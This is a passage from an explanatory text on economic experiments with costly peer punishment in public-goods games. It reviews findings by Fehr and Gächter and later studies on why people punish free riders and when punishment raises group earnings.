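Strangers gave about three times as much with punishment as without it, and partners more than twice as much. The difference appeared in every stranger session and in all ten partner groups, whichever condition came first. In the last round with punishment, 33 of the 40 partners (82.5 percent) gave everything they had. In one group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and 20 tokens each in the last round with it.

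Punishment worked better in some groups than in others. Eight partner groups averaged more than 19 tokens in the last round, but the other two averaged only 13.5 and 10.5. In the group with the lowest average, contributions varied so much that some members must have been giving nearly everything and others almost nothing, even after nine rounds of being able to punish one another.

Strangers never settled on a common contribution. In their last round with punishment, contributions were spread across the whole range, and only 14 percent chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. In that round 8 percent gave nothing, compared with 75 percent in the last round without punishment. Over all rounds with punishment, 57 percent of partners' contributions were within 2 tokens of the average of the other three group members, compared with 26 percent of strangers' contributions.

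In the last round, partners gave about 6 tokens more than strangers. This is puzzling in game theory because, with no later rounds to consider, both kinds of group faced the same choices and payoffs. But partners had spent nine rounds learning what their group expected, while strangers had met a different mix of people each time. Fehr and Gächter conclude that experience shapes behavior in ways that the available strategies and payoffs alone cannot explain.

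### Threat and response

Contributions changed as soon as the researchers introduced or removed punishment. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in round 11, the first round that allowed it. Players chose those contributions before anyone in the session had punished anyone or been punished, so they must have expected free riding to become costly. A model in which selfish players learn only from their own past earnings cannot explain this jump.

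Part of the jump might have come from starting a new game, since contributions can recover after a restart even when the rules stay the same. Two results suggest that the restart was not the main cause. All six partner groups that began without punishment contributed more in round 11 than in round 1, whereas a restart alone would be expected to return them to roughly their round 1 level. In the sessions that began with punishment, contributions fell immediately when it was removed, even though those players were also starting a new game.

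The punishment members received made the threat credible. The further they fell short of the others' contributions, the more they were punished. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the other three received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed 68 percent of their first-stage earnings. At that rate, a lone free rider with 44 tokens would lose about 30, well above the 12 needed to deter free riding.

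Smaller shortfalls also drew punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's statistical analysis, each token by which a partner fell short of the others' average brought about 0.42 more points. Among strangers, it brought about 0.24. These figures allow a rough comparison with the 0.6 tokens that a member gains by withholding a token:

| Groups | Average contribution | First-stage earnings at that level | Extra loss for each token withheld |
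|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 17.0 | 30.2 | About 1.3 |
| Strangers | 11.5 | 26.9 | About 0.65 |

Withholding a token cost partners about twice as much as they gained, while for strangers the cost and gain were nearly equal. A selfish stranger therefore had little reason to raise contributions to the group average. This may help explain why partners contributed almost everything while strangers stayed at around 12 tokens, though the calculation assumes that each additional token withheld adds the same amount of punishment.

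Members who gave more than the average received much less punishment, and the amount didn't vary systematically with how far above the average they were. Punishment therefore put pressure on the lowest contributors to give more, but it gave nobody a reason to give more than the average. The average can still rise when the lowest contributors give more, and members who had been close to it may then be below it.

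Most people responded to punishment by giving more. In 125 cases, a partner who had given less than the full 20 tokens was punished. In 89 percent of these cases, that partner gave more in the next round, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. Among strangers, 78 percent of 368 such cases led to an increase, which averaged 3.8 tokens.

The strangers were about to join a new group, so they could not have raised their contributions to appease the people who had just punished them. They presumably expected other people to punish them too. But these percentages probably overstate the effect of punishment. Someone who gives unusually little in one round is likely to give more in the next anyway, and Fehr and Gächter do not compare punished members with equally low contributors who escaped punishment. The immediate jump in contributions is better evidence of deterrence because it does not depend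 on who was punished.

Punishment raised contributions most among people who otherwise free rode. Fehr and Gächter classified members as free riders if they gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. By this definition, 53 percent of strangers and 20 percent of partners were free riders. With punishment, they gave 10 to 12 tokens more per round.

### What the groups earned

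In round 1, groups with punishment earned roughly 40 percent less than groups without it, among both partners and strangers. This figure comes from the 1999 working paper because the published article mentions an initial loss without giving its size. Among partners, groups with punishment earned more from round 4 onward and were about 20 percent ahead in round 10. Among strangers, they earned more only in the last two rounds and were about 10 percent ahead in the final one.

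Earnings improved relative to the rounds without punishment for two reasons. Partners in particular contributed more as the rounds went on, so they punished less. Meanwhile, contributions without punishment fell, so the 20 percent gain in round 10 is measured against groups in which cooperation had nearly collapsed.

Even then, punishment was using up much of what the extra contributions produced. If every member gives *g* tokens in this game, each earns 20 + 0.6 × *g* before any punishment. The last-round averages imply the following approximate earnings per member:

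| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment, before its costs | With punishment, after its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 21.9 | 30.9 | 26 |
| Strangers | 21.1 | 27.4 | 23 |

The last column applies the reported gains of 20 and 10 percent to the first column. Partners produced about 9 extra tokens each and kept about half, while strangers produced about 6 and kept about a third. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, members who believe the threat of punishment should all contribute, so nobody has to punish. But these groups were still spending heavily on punishment in the last round.

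Over the ten rounds, strangers must have lost money from having punishment available. They earned less with punishment than without it in eight rounds, and their initial loss of 40 percent was larger than their gains in the last two rounds combined. Partners earned more with punishment in seven of the ten rounds, and a longer game would have given them more time to recover their early losses.

Some people lost more than others. The people Fehr and Gächter classified as free riders earned 24 percent less with punishment than without it among strangers, and 16 percent less among partners. They received more punishment than others did, and they kept less of their endowment than they did without punishment. Other members' higher contributions made up for part of this loss.

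### Perfect strangers at a fixed price

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with strangers, some players might have punished free riders in the hope of benefiting from their better behavior later. With 24 people in a session, a player had less than a 0.05 percent chance of being in a group with the same three people in the next round, but was quite likely to meet at least one of them again at some point.

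Fehr and Gächter checked this in two additional perfect-stranger sessions with 48 people, who played six rounds with punishment and then six without. Their contributions did not differ significantly from those of people in the ordinary stranger sessions, and they punished low contributors just as heavily. They still punished in the final round, when no future benefit was possible for anyone.

The same two economists published a much larger perfect-stranger experiment in 2002, with 240 participants. Participants played the same four-player game for six rounds with punishment and six without, and the order was again reversed in some sessions. Each unit a player spent on punishment now always took three units from the punished player. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it.

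About 84 percent of participants in this experiment punished someone at least once in the six rounds, and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one.

The economists called this behavior altruistic punishment, meaning punishment that costs the punisher money and brings them no material gain. The punisher could benefit indirectly if a reformed free rider encouraged other people to contribute and some of them were later in the punisher's group, but this benefit would be very small and uncertain, and it could not explain punishment in the last round.

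The name describes who pays and who benefits. It does not imply that punishers meant to help anyone, so a person who punished purely out of anger would also fit the definition.

### Disapproval without fines

A punishment point takes money from the recipient and shows them that somebody objects to what they did. In an experiment published in 2003, the economist David Masclet and colleagues separated these effects by letting members of some groups assign each other points that expressed disapproval but did not change anyone's earnings.

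Contributions also rose in groups whose points took no money away. At first they rose about as much as in groups with monetary punishment, but over time monetary punishment led to higher contributions. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* supports the same conclusion with a longer experiment of 40 rounds.

Fear of losing earnings cannot explain the initial rise, because disapproval removes no tokens. Some people presumably dislike being disapproved of. Members may also learn from the points how much the others expect them to give, which would help conditional cooperators settle on a higher level. In either case, part of the effect of ordinary punishment may have little to do with the money it takes.

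Players in the shared-resource experiments also responded to criticism. When they could talk but not impose fines, they learned only the group's total after each round, so they knew that someone had broken the agreement but not who. They still scolded the unknown offender. Ostrom quotes one complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" and reports that those who had broken the agreement tended to return to the agreed level after hearing such remarks.

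Disapproval points are free, so a group keeps everything it gains from higher contributions. In the standard game, if each of four members gives 5 more tokens, each earns 3 more. Disapproval can therefore leave a group better off than punishment does, even when it raises contributions by less, provided that the increase lasts.

### Cause, motive and the rules of the game

The evidence that punishment caused the higher contributions is unusually strong, because the same people gave more when punishment was possible, whichever condition came first. However, Fehr and Gächter let members see what each of the others had given only in the rounds with punishment. In the other rounds, members saw only the group's total. People might have contributed more because others could see what they gave.

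Fehr and Gächter tested this by running two more sessions without punishment in which members did see individual contributions. People gave the same amounts as in the main sessions. Fehr and Gächter also cite earlier experiments in which this information either made no difference or slightly reduced contributions. The added information is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

The comparison gives much weaker evidence about why people punish. Perfect-stranger matching rules out a direct financial return from punishing, but inequality aversion and a desire to retaliate for unkind treatment would both lead contributors to punish free riders. The researchers also asked separate participants how angry they would feel toward a free rider, but switching punishment on and off cannot show whether anger caused anyone to punish.

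An increase under one set of rules also doesn't guarantee an increase under another. Fehr and Gächter kept the group size, the MPCR and the price of punishment the same throughout. They also hid punishers' identities, so nobody could retaliate against a particular punisher in the next round. Punishment might be less common or less effective if it were more expensive, or if members could see who had punished them.

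The effect on earnings differed between the two early experiments. With fines alone, Ostrom and colleagues' groups lost everything they had gained, while Fehr and Gächter's partners were about 20 percent ahead by the last round. The experiments also differed in group size, the price of sanctions, what members knew about one another, and whether they were sharing a resource or funding a project. To find out which differences mattered, researchers had to vary the rules while keeping punishment available.

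## Experiments and measurements that probe why people punish

A contributor who pays to punish a free rider may be angry, may want to narrow the gap in earnings, or may hope for better behavior in later rounds. In an ordinary public-goods game, these motives all lead to the same choice. Researchers separate them by changing a feature of the game that should matter for only one of them.

| Motive | Change to the game | What the motive predicts |
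|---|---|---|
| Future gain | Keep punishment secret until the game is over | Less punishment |
| Equal earnings | Let each token spent remove only one token | No punishment |
| Equal earnings | Assign incomes at random | Punishment of high earners, though nobody free rode |
| Anger at a personal loss | Let people who lost nothing punish | Little punishment |
| Conformity to the majority | Make defection the usual behavior | Punishment of cooperators |
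| Spite | Compare the targets | Punishment of cooperators as well as free riders |
| Confusion | Compare the targets | Punishment that falls on people at random |

### Keeping punishment secret

Perfect-stranger matching stops punishers from profiting directly, but they might still hope that a reformed free rider will lead people they meet later to behave better. They might also mistake a single encounter for the start of a longer relationship. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) made both explanations less plausible by keeping punishment secret.

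In one experiment, 132 people from Boston-area universities played the standard four-player game, with punishment at 3:1 and new groups every round. In two sessions, players learned after each round how much punishment they had received. In the other four, they learned only the total, after ten rounds. Secret punishment cannot change anyone's behavior during those ten rounds, so people who punish to improve behavior, whether to benefit themselves or the target's next partners, should punish less when it is secret.

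In an average round, about 35 percent of players punished someone when punishment was secret, compared with 24 percent when it was visible. Players also contributed more when punishment was secret, 60 to 65 percent of their endowment compared with 35 to 45 percent. After learning their totals, the players in the secret sessions played another ten rounds under the same rules, and contributions and punishment followed much the same course as before.

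The finding that secrecy did not lower contributions is more secure than the apparent increase. Only two sessions had visible punishment. One of them was held on the same day as the secret session with the lowest contributions, and people gave similar amounts in both, so the difference may have more to do with who turned up than with secrecy. Fudenberg and Pathak offer no explanation for an increase.

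The players in the secret sessions kept contributing without seeing any punishment. Someone who gave 10 tokens less than the others' average received about 2.2 more punishment points, which removed about 6.6 tokens. A player gains only 6 tokens by withholding 10, so giving less would have left them slightly worse off.

These results are hard to explain if punishment is a calculated investment. They fit the milder misfire account much better, since anger that was useful in lasting relationships could still lead people to punish when it can bring no later benefit. The secrecy also ended eventually, so punishers could look forward to free riders learning that somebody had objected.

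People who punish in one-shot games may still believe that punishment works. *Motives for Costly Peer Punishment in a Private-Public Goods Game* (Hajny, 2025) surveyed 138 people about a one-shot game in which members could also pay for a private solution to a shared problem. Those who thought punishment was effective at enforcing cooperation or deterring free riders assigned more of it. But the survey cannot show that this belief caused them to punish, because people who want to punish for other reasons may persuade themselves that it helps.

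### When punishment cannot narrow the gap

In Falk and colleagues' three-player prisoner's dilemma, about 60 percent of cooperators punished defectors even when doing so could not narrow the gap in earnings. If all three players cooperated, each earned 36 tokens. A lone defector earned 44 and left the other two with 24. Because each token spent on punishment took only one token from the defector, a cooperator would remain 20 tokens behind however much they spent.

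When removing one token cost one token, those who punished removed an average of 8.0. In another version, where each token spent removed 2.5 from a defector, punishers removed 8.3. Punishers at the 1:1 ratio therefore paid about two and a half times as much to do almost the same damage, as if they had a suitable loss in mind and were willing to pay what it cost.

The second version also tested the Bolton–Ockenfels model, which predicts that cooperators will punish only other cooperators when that is cheaper than punishing defectors. It was cheaper here, because each token spent removed 3⅓ from a cooperator. Yet of the 73 cooperators, 45 punished only defectors, 5 punished both defectors and cooperators, and none punished only cooperators. People evidently cared about what particular individuals had done or earned, not just about their own position relative to the group.

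A later experiment is more compatible with the idea that people punish to make payoffs more equal. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) had 272 students in Nottingham play a one-shot public-goods game. A random draw set each person's price of punishment at 3:1 or 1:1. Players learned their price only after contributing, so it could not affect what they gave. Among conditional cooperators who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 60 percent punished that person at 3:1 and 29 percent at 1:1. Average spending on punishment fell from 1.19 tokens at 3:1 to 0.56 at 1:1.

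At the less effective ratio, Falk and colleagues' cooperators spent much more on punishment, while those in Nottingham spent about half as much. The drop in Nottingham probably overstates the importance of equality, because a token at 1:1 also does only a third as much harm, which would discourage some people who cared only about retaliation. In both experiments, however, at least a substantial minority paid to harm someone without narrowing the gap between their earnings.

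### Unequal incomes without free riders

In 2007, the political scientist Christopher Dawes and colleagues published the reverse test, in which incomes were unequal but nobody had done anything to deserve punishment. A computer gave each member of a four-person group a random income, so nobody had contributed or free ridden. Members saw one another's incomes and could pay 1 token to add 3 to someone else's income or remove 3 from it. They played five rounds, each with new people.

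Even so, 68 percent of the players reduced someone's income at least once. They took the most from the highest earners and gave the most to the lowest. Some people will pay to reduce inequality even when nobody is to blame for it. But the players had little to do except change one another's incomes, which may have encouraged them to do so. The experiment also cannot show how much this motive matters when a free rider is present.

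Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tested whether inequality aversion motivates punishment when there are free riders in the group. Their 320 participants in Nice played a one-shot public-goods game in groups of four. In some groups, each member started with 240 units, while in others the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. After everyone had contributed, the researchers redistributed earnings in some groups by taxing all members at the same rate and dividing the proceeds equally. Members could then punish one another, and each unit they spent took three from the person punished.

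The players did not know about the punishment stage when they contributed, so fear of punishment could not have affected how much they gave. If people punish free riders to equalize earnings, those who care most about equality should punish most, and people should punish less after redistribution has made earnings more equal.

Andersson and colleagues registered these predictions before collecting the data, and neither held. They measured inequality aversion by having participants make a series of choices about dividing money between themselves and another person. People who scored as inequality averse did not punish free riders significantly more than others did. Redistribution also did not significantly change the amount of punishment, either overall or among inequality-averse people. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects, so it would probably have detected a strong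 relationship.

The measure may be part of the problem, because choices about dividing money with a stranger may not show how much someone minds earning less than a person who has just taken advantage of them. Nunnari and Pozzi's finding that people dislike being behind more in strategic games than in simple division tasks is consistent with this. In the Nice experiment, a questionnaire on people's readiness to retaliate against unkind treatment did predict punishment.

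In a further analysis that they had not preregistered, Andersson and colleagues found a sign of egalitarian punishment in the groups with unequal endowments. Without redistribution, below-average contributors received about 3.1 more units of punishment for every additional 100 units they had earned. With redistribution, the increase was 0.7 units and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A pattern found by searching the data afterward could have arisen by chance, so another experiment would have to confirm it. If it holds, inequality affects which free riders people punish more than it affects the total amount of punishment.

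### Anger and the satisfaction of punishing

Fehr and Gächter open their 1999 paper with the fuel shortage of 1979, when American drivers who cut in line at gas stations got into fistfights and one was shot dead. The other drivers were unlikely to meet the line-cutter again, so they had little to gain from a fight. Fehr and Gächter draw on a suggestion by the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank that emotions make threats credible. If others know that you will become angry enough to punish them even at a loss to yourself, they have a reason not to provoke you.

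To find out whether free riding provokes such anger, Fehr and Gächter described situations from the game and asked people how they would feel. The median rating of anger at a free rider in a group of high contributors was 6 on a seven-point scale. People reported more anger the further the free rider fell short of the others. This resembled the pattern of punishment, as one would expect if anger caused people to punish, but these people were only imagining the situation.

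Weber and colleagues instead had participants rate thirteen emotions toward each real member of their group, before learning how much punishment they themselves had received. Anger again increased with a member's shortfall, and angrier people spent more on punishment. But so did people who reported more contempt, envy, irritation or jealousy, which makes it hard to single out anger. Participants also gave these ratings after deciding whether to punish, so some may have reported strong feelings to justify having punished.

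Brain scans avoid some of the problems with self-reports. In a study published in 2004, the neuroscientist Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned a small group of men playing a trust game. One player could entrust money to another, who received four times the amount and could either return half the total or keep everything. If the second player kept everything, the first had a minute to decide on a punishment while the scanner measured blood flow in his brain.

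The researchers compared punishment that took money from the other player with purely symbolic punishment. The dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when the punishment took money. Men with more activity in this region when punishing was free also spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. This makes it less likely that the activity was only a result of spending money, and suggests that people who expected more satisfaction from punishing were willing to pay more for it.

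The scans don't show why the men punished. The dorsal striatum is active in many tasks, so its activity does not prove that someone is feeling pleasure. Even if it did, the pleasure could come from revenge, from seeing a norm upheld or from narrowing a gap in earnings. The men were also responding to one person who had betrayed their trust, which may feel more personal than a low contribution in a group of four.

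### Victims and bystanders

Anger at being exploited and anger at unfairness in general are hard to distinguish in a public-goods game, because a free rider costs every other member money. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, separated victims from bystanders in a game played by 315 students at the University of Miami. Three players received $5 each, and one could take money from a second while the third watched. Each participant was either the second or the third player. Without the participants' knowledge, a computer program played the other roles and took either $4 or nothing.

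In the next round, everyone received another $5. The participant could give money to the player who had made the decision, do nothing, or pay to reduce that player's earnings at a ratio of 4:1. Nobody else would see this choice. Pedersen and colleagues included the option to give because a player who can only punish or do nothing may feel that the experimenter expects punishment.

| When the other player took $4 | Victims | Bystanders |
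|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 61 | 65 |
| Punished at all | 21 | 11 |
| Removed at least $4 | 13 | 2 |
| Anger, from 0 to 5, adjusted for envy | 1.28 | 0.53 |

Bystanders were hardly angrier than those who had watched a player take nothing, whose anger averaged 0.41. Victims were angrier than bystanders, but differences in how unfair or morally wrong people thought the behavior was did not explain why. Bystanders mainly reported envy of the player who now had $9. Envy was lower among 45 additional bystanders who had started the first round with $9 themselves.

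Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the case for altruistic punishment is overstated. In earlier experiments, many bystanders paid to punish someone who shared money unfairly with another person. But those bystanders often had to decide in advance how they would respond to each possible division, and people are poor at predicting their own feelings. When Pedersen and colleagues presented their game to online participants as hypothetical, 16 percent of bystanders said they would remove at least $4, while 3 percent did so in the real game. The hypothetical bystanders, both in this sample and in a separate student sample, expected to be much angrier than the real bystanders were.

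The same doubt applies less strongly to the imagined free riders of Fehr and Gächter, who asked participants to imagine having contributed, which made them victims. In Pedersen and colleagues' student sample, those who imagined being victims expected an anger level of 1.44, close to the 1.28 that real victims reported. The online participants overestimated the anger, expecting a level of 2.04.

Defenders of altruistic punishment can point out that 11 of the 65 bystanders did pay something, and that a larger experiment might have shown that such mild punishment is real. Pedersen and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Johan Almenberg and colleagues, who let bystanders reward as well as punish and still found a small amount of punishment when one player gave another nothing. However, those participants knew that their decisions might not count.

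Pedersen and colleagues also changed several features of the earlier games at once, so they cannot say which change reduced punishment. The evidence on advance decisions does not clearly favor their explanation. When Falk and colleagues let 102 people respond to what the other players had actually done, about 70 percent of cooperators punished defectors, roughly the same share as when people decided in advance, and the average punishment was almost twice as severe. But those cooperators were victims, and bystanders might respond differently.

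Players could recognize one another from round to round and had not been told how many rounds there would be, so a victim might have punished to avoid being robbed again. The experiment is good evidence that people respond more strongly to their own losses than to a stranger's, but it does not show that the victims wanted revenge for its own sake.

### Enforcing a norm

The bystanders studied by Pedersen and colleagues punished less than we would expect if disapproval of unfair behavior were enough to make people punish. A norm may still influence whom people punish once they have a personal reason to do so. The norm could be that everyone should cooperate, or simply that everyone should do what most others do.

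Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested whether people punish defection itself or nonconformity by varying how often participants' partners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. If people punish nonconformity, they should punish defectors when most partners cooperate and cooperators when most partners defect. Participants did punish defection more when cooperation was common. But they were much less likely to punish cooperation when defection was common, and they punished cooperators more often when most partners cooperated, even though cooperators were then conforming. A simple wish to enforce conformity cannot explain this pattern.

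Cooperation by others can still make defection seem worse. In Weber and colleagues' first experiment, conditional cooperators were more likely to punish a low contributor when the other members had given more, perhaps because high contributions signaled what the group expected. People who would not contribute voluntarily were less likely to do so. This suggests that a norm of cooperation affects how strongly some people react to free riding. It does not show that they would defend the norm if its violation had cost them nothing.

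### Free riders who punish

Some punishment cannot be a response to unfairness. In Falk and colleagues' game, when punishment removed more from the target than it cost the punisher, 34 percent of defectors punished cooperators and 40 percent punished other defectors. The cooperators had done nothing unfair to the punishers, and the other defectors had behaved no worse than the punishers themselves. When punishment removed only as much as it cost, just 1 of 46 defectors punished anyone.

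Falk and colleagues attribute this to one kind of spite, the desire to get further ahead of others. At 1:1, punishment cannot increase a lead, so a person with this motive has no reason to pay for it. The higher price of doing harm could also explain part of the drop, but cooperators facing the same change were nearly as likely to punish defectors as before. When players responded to actual choices instead of deciding in advance, 4 of the 23 defectors (17 percent) punished cooperators, but that sample is too small to give a reliable estimate.

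People can punish out of spite or out of a sense of fairness. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) compared how people responded to unfair offers in an ultimatum game with how they divided money when the recipient had no say. Some of those who rejected unfair offers divided the money generously, while others divided it selfishly. It is hard to attribute the selfish group's rejections to a concern for fairness.

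However, someone who refuses to cooperate in one game is not necessarily a free rider by disposition. Weber and colleagues therefore used the contribution table described earlier to classify people before they played a game with punishment, and counted those who wrote zero in every row as free riders.

In the first of their two experiments, with 184 students, these free riders gave an average of 1.85 out of 20 tokens in a one-shot game without punishment, compared with 7.39 for conditional cooperators. When punishment was possible, they gave almost as much as conditional cooperators did. They were also at least as likely to punish people who had given less than themselves:

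| Experiment and ratio | Free riders who punished | Conditional cooperators who punished |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2:1 | 57% | 44% |
| Second, 3:1 | 71% | 60% |
| Second, 1:1 | 39% | 29% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and each comparison involves fewer than 80 people who had met a lower contributor. A modest difference in either direction remains possible, but the experiments do not support the idea that free riders leave punishment to others. The two types also reported similar anger toward low contributors.

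Unlike most of the defectors in Falk and colleagues' game, the free riders in Nottingham punished even when each unit they spent took only one unit from the target. Before they could punish, many of them had contributed to avoid being punished themselves and then found that someone else had given less, so they had been exploited just as a willing contributor would be. Weber and colleagues suggest that nobody likes being exploited, including people who are happy to exploit others.

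A larger experiment shows more overlap between cooperation and punishment. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, classified 628 people by both tendencies and found them aligned in most people. But a sizable share of free riders punished low contributors, and some conditional cooperators did not punish at all. Neither experiment supports models in which every punisher is also a willing contributor.

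Burton-Chellew and a colleague ran a game with 420 people in which a minority were immune to punishment. The immune players were surrounded by people who contributed a lot, so any conditional cooperators among them should have kept giving. On average, the immune players learned to stop contributing, yet they often continued to punish others. This is hard to reconcile with a single altruistic tendency to cooperate and to punish those who do not. It also suggests that some contributions in ordinary punishment games come from fear of punishment, even among people who look like willing contributors.

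The 2019 review *Punishment* likewise concludes that several lines of evidence contradict the assumption that punishers are cooperative people. This is a serious problem for the theory of strong reciprocity, but it may benefit the group, since more people are available to punish free riders than the number of willing contributors would suggest.

### Mistakes

Confusion seems to account for part of what people contribute, so it is reasonable to suspect that some players also punish because they misunderstand the game. In an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated information about payoffs from information about other people's decisions. They attribute the decline in contributions mainly to players learning which choices earn them more. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players learned to earn more even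 when the other group members were computer players choosing at random. They did so in groups of 12 and at an MPCR of 0.8, where the effect of a player's own choice on their payoff is hard to detect.

Players' punishment doesn't follow the pattern that errors would produce. When people can only punish or do nothing, every slip counts as punishment, so mistakes inflate the total. But careless punishers would hit high and low contributors about equally often. In each set of ten rounds that Fudenberg and Pathak ran, 78 to 98 percent of punishment went to someone who had given less than the average of the other members. Players also saw what each punishment cost them, and nearly a third still punished in the last round.

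Confusion could still affect how researchers interpret punishers' motives. Someone who contributes by mistake and then punishes others for keeping their money looks like a cooperator enforcing a norm, but may only be annoyed at having earned less. Evidence that people misunderstand contributions therefore weakens the case for altruistic motives, even though it does not account for the punishment itself.

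### Altruistic effects and selfish feelings

Part of the dispute over altruistic punishment is about what "altruistic" means. Fehr and Gächter's definition includes even pure revenge, as long as the punisher gains nothing material from it. Pedersen and colleagues require evidence that the psychology behind punishment evolved to benefit others, which revenge does not provide.

The experiments support altruistic punishment in Fehr and Gächter's sense much better than in the evolutionary sense. People punish at a loss even when they cannot expect a return, but mainly when a free rider has cost them something. Those who punish are not necessarily generous in other respects, and there is little evidence that they are trying to help the free rider's next partners.

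Retaliation has the strongest support as a motive, because only it can explain why people who would not contribute voluntarily punish free riders even when the punishment is secret and leaves the earnings gap unchanged. Anger probably drives much of this retaliation, although the ratings and brain scans do not establish this. A dislike of inequality seems to add to punishment when punishing costs little and the earnings gaps are large. Spite accounts for a smaller share of punishment, which falls on cooperators as well as free riders. Future gain may matter more among partners, where punishing can raise the punisher's later earnings.

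A group that relies on retaliation to punish free riders also risks further retaliation, because the free riders it punishes have suffered a loss too and may not accept that they deserved it.

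## Experiments on when punishment raises earnings as well as contributions

In the standard four-player game, a punishment point at 3:1 destroys 4 tokens, because the punisher spends 1 and the target loses 3. A contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, since it pays out 1.6 and costs the contributor 1. Each point must therefore lead to about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions (4 ÷ 0.6) to offset the loss. Those contributions can come in later rounds, and from people who contribute only because they expect punishment otherwise.

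For a point that costs 1 token and removes *r*, the general rule is:

extra contributions needed per point = (1 + *r*) ÷ (*a* × *n* − 1)

A punishment point that removes more tokens has to produce a larger gain, but the group needs fewer such points. In the standard game, deterring a selfish player who would be the only free rider takes a loss of more than 12 tokens. The table applies the rule to this game and shows how many points are needed to impose that loss.

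| Ratio | Extra contributions needed per point | Points needed to deter | Cost to the punishers | Total destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 3.3 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 2:1 | 5.0 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 3:1 | 6.7 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4:1 | 8.3 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The group as a whole loses almost the same amount at any ratio from 2:1 upward, but the punishers' share of that loss falls as the ratio rises. A higher ratio would therefore do little for the group if people were always willing to pay for enough punishment to deter free riding. It can make a large difference if people punish less when punishing is expensive, because free riders then have less to fear.

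### Stronger punishment

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied only the ratio. Their 120 participants in England played ten rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four. Six groups played at each ratio from 1:1 to 4:1, and six played without punishment.

The ratio made no significant difference to contributions in the first round. In every later round, average contributions were higher the stronger the punishment. They declined over time at 1:1, stayed roughly level at 2:1 and rose at 3:1 and 4:1. The last column below shows how much more each treatment contributed than the groups that could not punish, divided by the number of points bought.

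| Ratio | Average contribution | Net earnings, all rounds | Net earnings, last five rounds | Points bought | Extra tokens contributed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 22.8 | 21.1 | – | – |
| 1:1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 300 | 2.7 |
| 2:1 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 256 | 6.7 |
| 3:1 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 202 | 13 |
| 4:1 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 102 | 29 |

At 1:1, each punishment point brought in less than the 3.3 tokens needed to break even, and groups ended up slightly poorer than those without punishment. At 4:1, each point brought in more than three times the break-even amount, and players bought so few points that punishment destroyed a total of 510 tokens, compared with 808 at 3:1. Cumulative earnings exceeded those of groups without punishment by round 4 at 4:1, round 7 at 3:1 and round 9 at 2:1.

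The gains at 3:1 and 4:1 are statistically significant, but the results at the lower ratios are less certain. In the published version, Nikiforakis and Normann (2007) conclude that punishment reduces welfare when the ratio is too low to prevent cooperation from decaying. But the loss at 1:1 was only half a token per member per round, and two of the six groups contributed 14 or more tokens on average. At 2:1, one group contributed 19 tokens on average and another contributed 5.

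Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the cost of a punishment point to the punisher and its impact on the target. According to Ambrus and Greiner's *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, the ratio of impact to cost ranged from 3:1 down to 1:3, at which punishers lost three times as much as their targets. Cooperation lasted only when punishment was cheap and did a lot of damage, but people also earned the least under these conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the extra contributions produced.

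Egas and Riedl attribute the effect on contributions to how much free riding goes unpunished. When punishing is expensive, people leave larger shortfalls unpunished, so members can contribute less without penalty.

The different earnings results probably have much to do with whether groups stayed together. Nikiforakis and Normann's groups did, so a member who punished early could change the behavior of the same three people for the rest of the game. Egas and Riedl used perfect strangers, who had no such chance. Fehr and Gächter's strangers likewise earned less with punishment until the last two rounds. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that matching was the cause.

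### The demand for punishment

Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, tested whether people buy less punishment when its price rises, as they do with most goods. If punishers are too angry to consider the price, it should not affect how much they punish.

The 216 participants played five rounds in groups of three and never met the same person twice. Each began a round with 10 experimental dollars, and the MPCR was 0.6. The computer randomly drew a price for taking one dollar from another member, and each player learned it only after contributing, so it could not have affected that round's contribution. Depending on the session, prices ranged from 0 to 30 cents, from 30 to 70 cents, or from 0 to $1.20.

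The table shows the average amount that one player took from another at four of these prices, with the cost calculated from it.

| Price of removing $1 | Removed from the target | Spent by the punisher | Lost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $1.95 | $0.10 | $2.05 |
| $0.10 | $1.62 | $0.16 | $1.78 |
| $0.60 | $0.49 | $0.29 | $0.78 |
| $1.20 | $0.38 | $0.46 | $0.84 |

People bought less punishment as the price rose, but they cut back much less than proportionally, so their spending rose. Players removed only about five times as much at 5 cents as at $1.20, although the price was one twenty-fourth as high. Some still punished at $1.20, when it cost them more than it cost the target. When punishing was free, players took over $3 on average from each of the other members, still mostly from free riders.

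In a 2007 article, Jeffrey Carpenter also found that people buy less punishment at higher prices. According to Nikiforakis and Normann, he raised the price as the game went on in one condition and lowered it in another.

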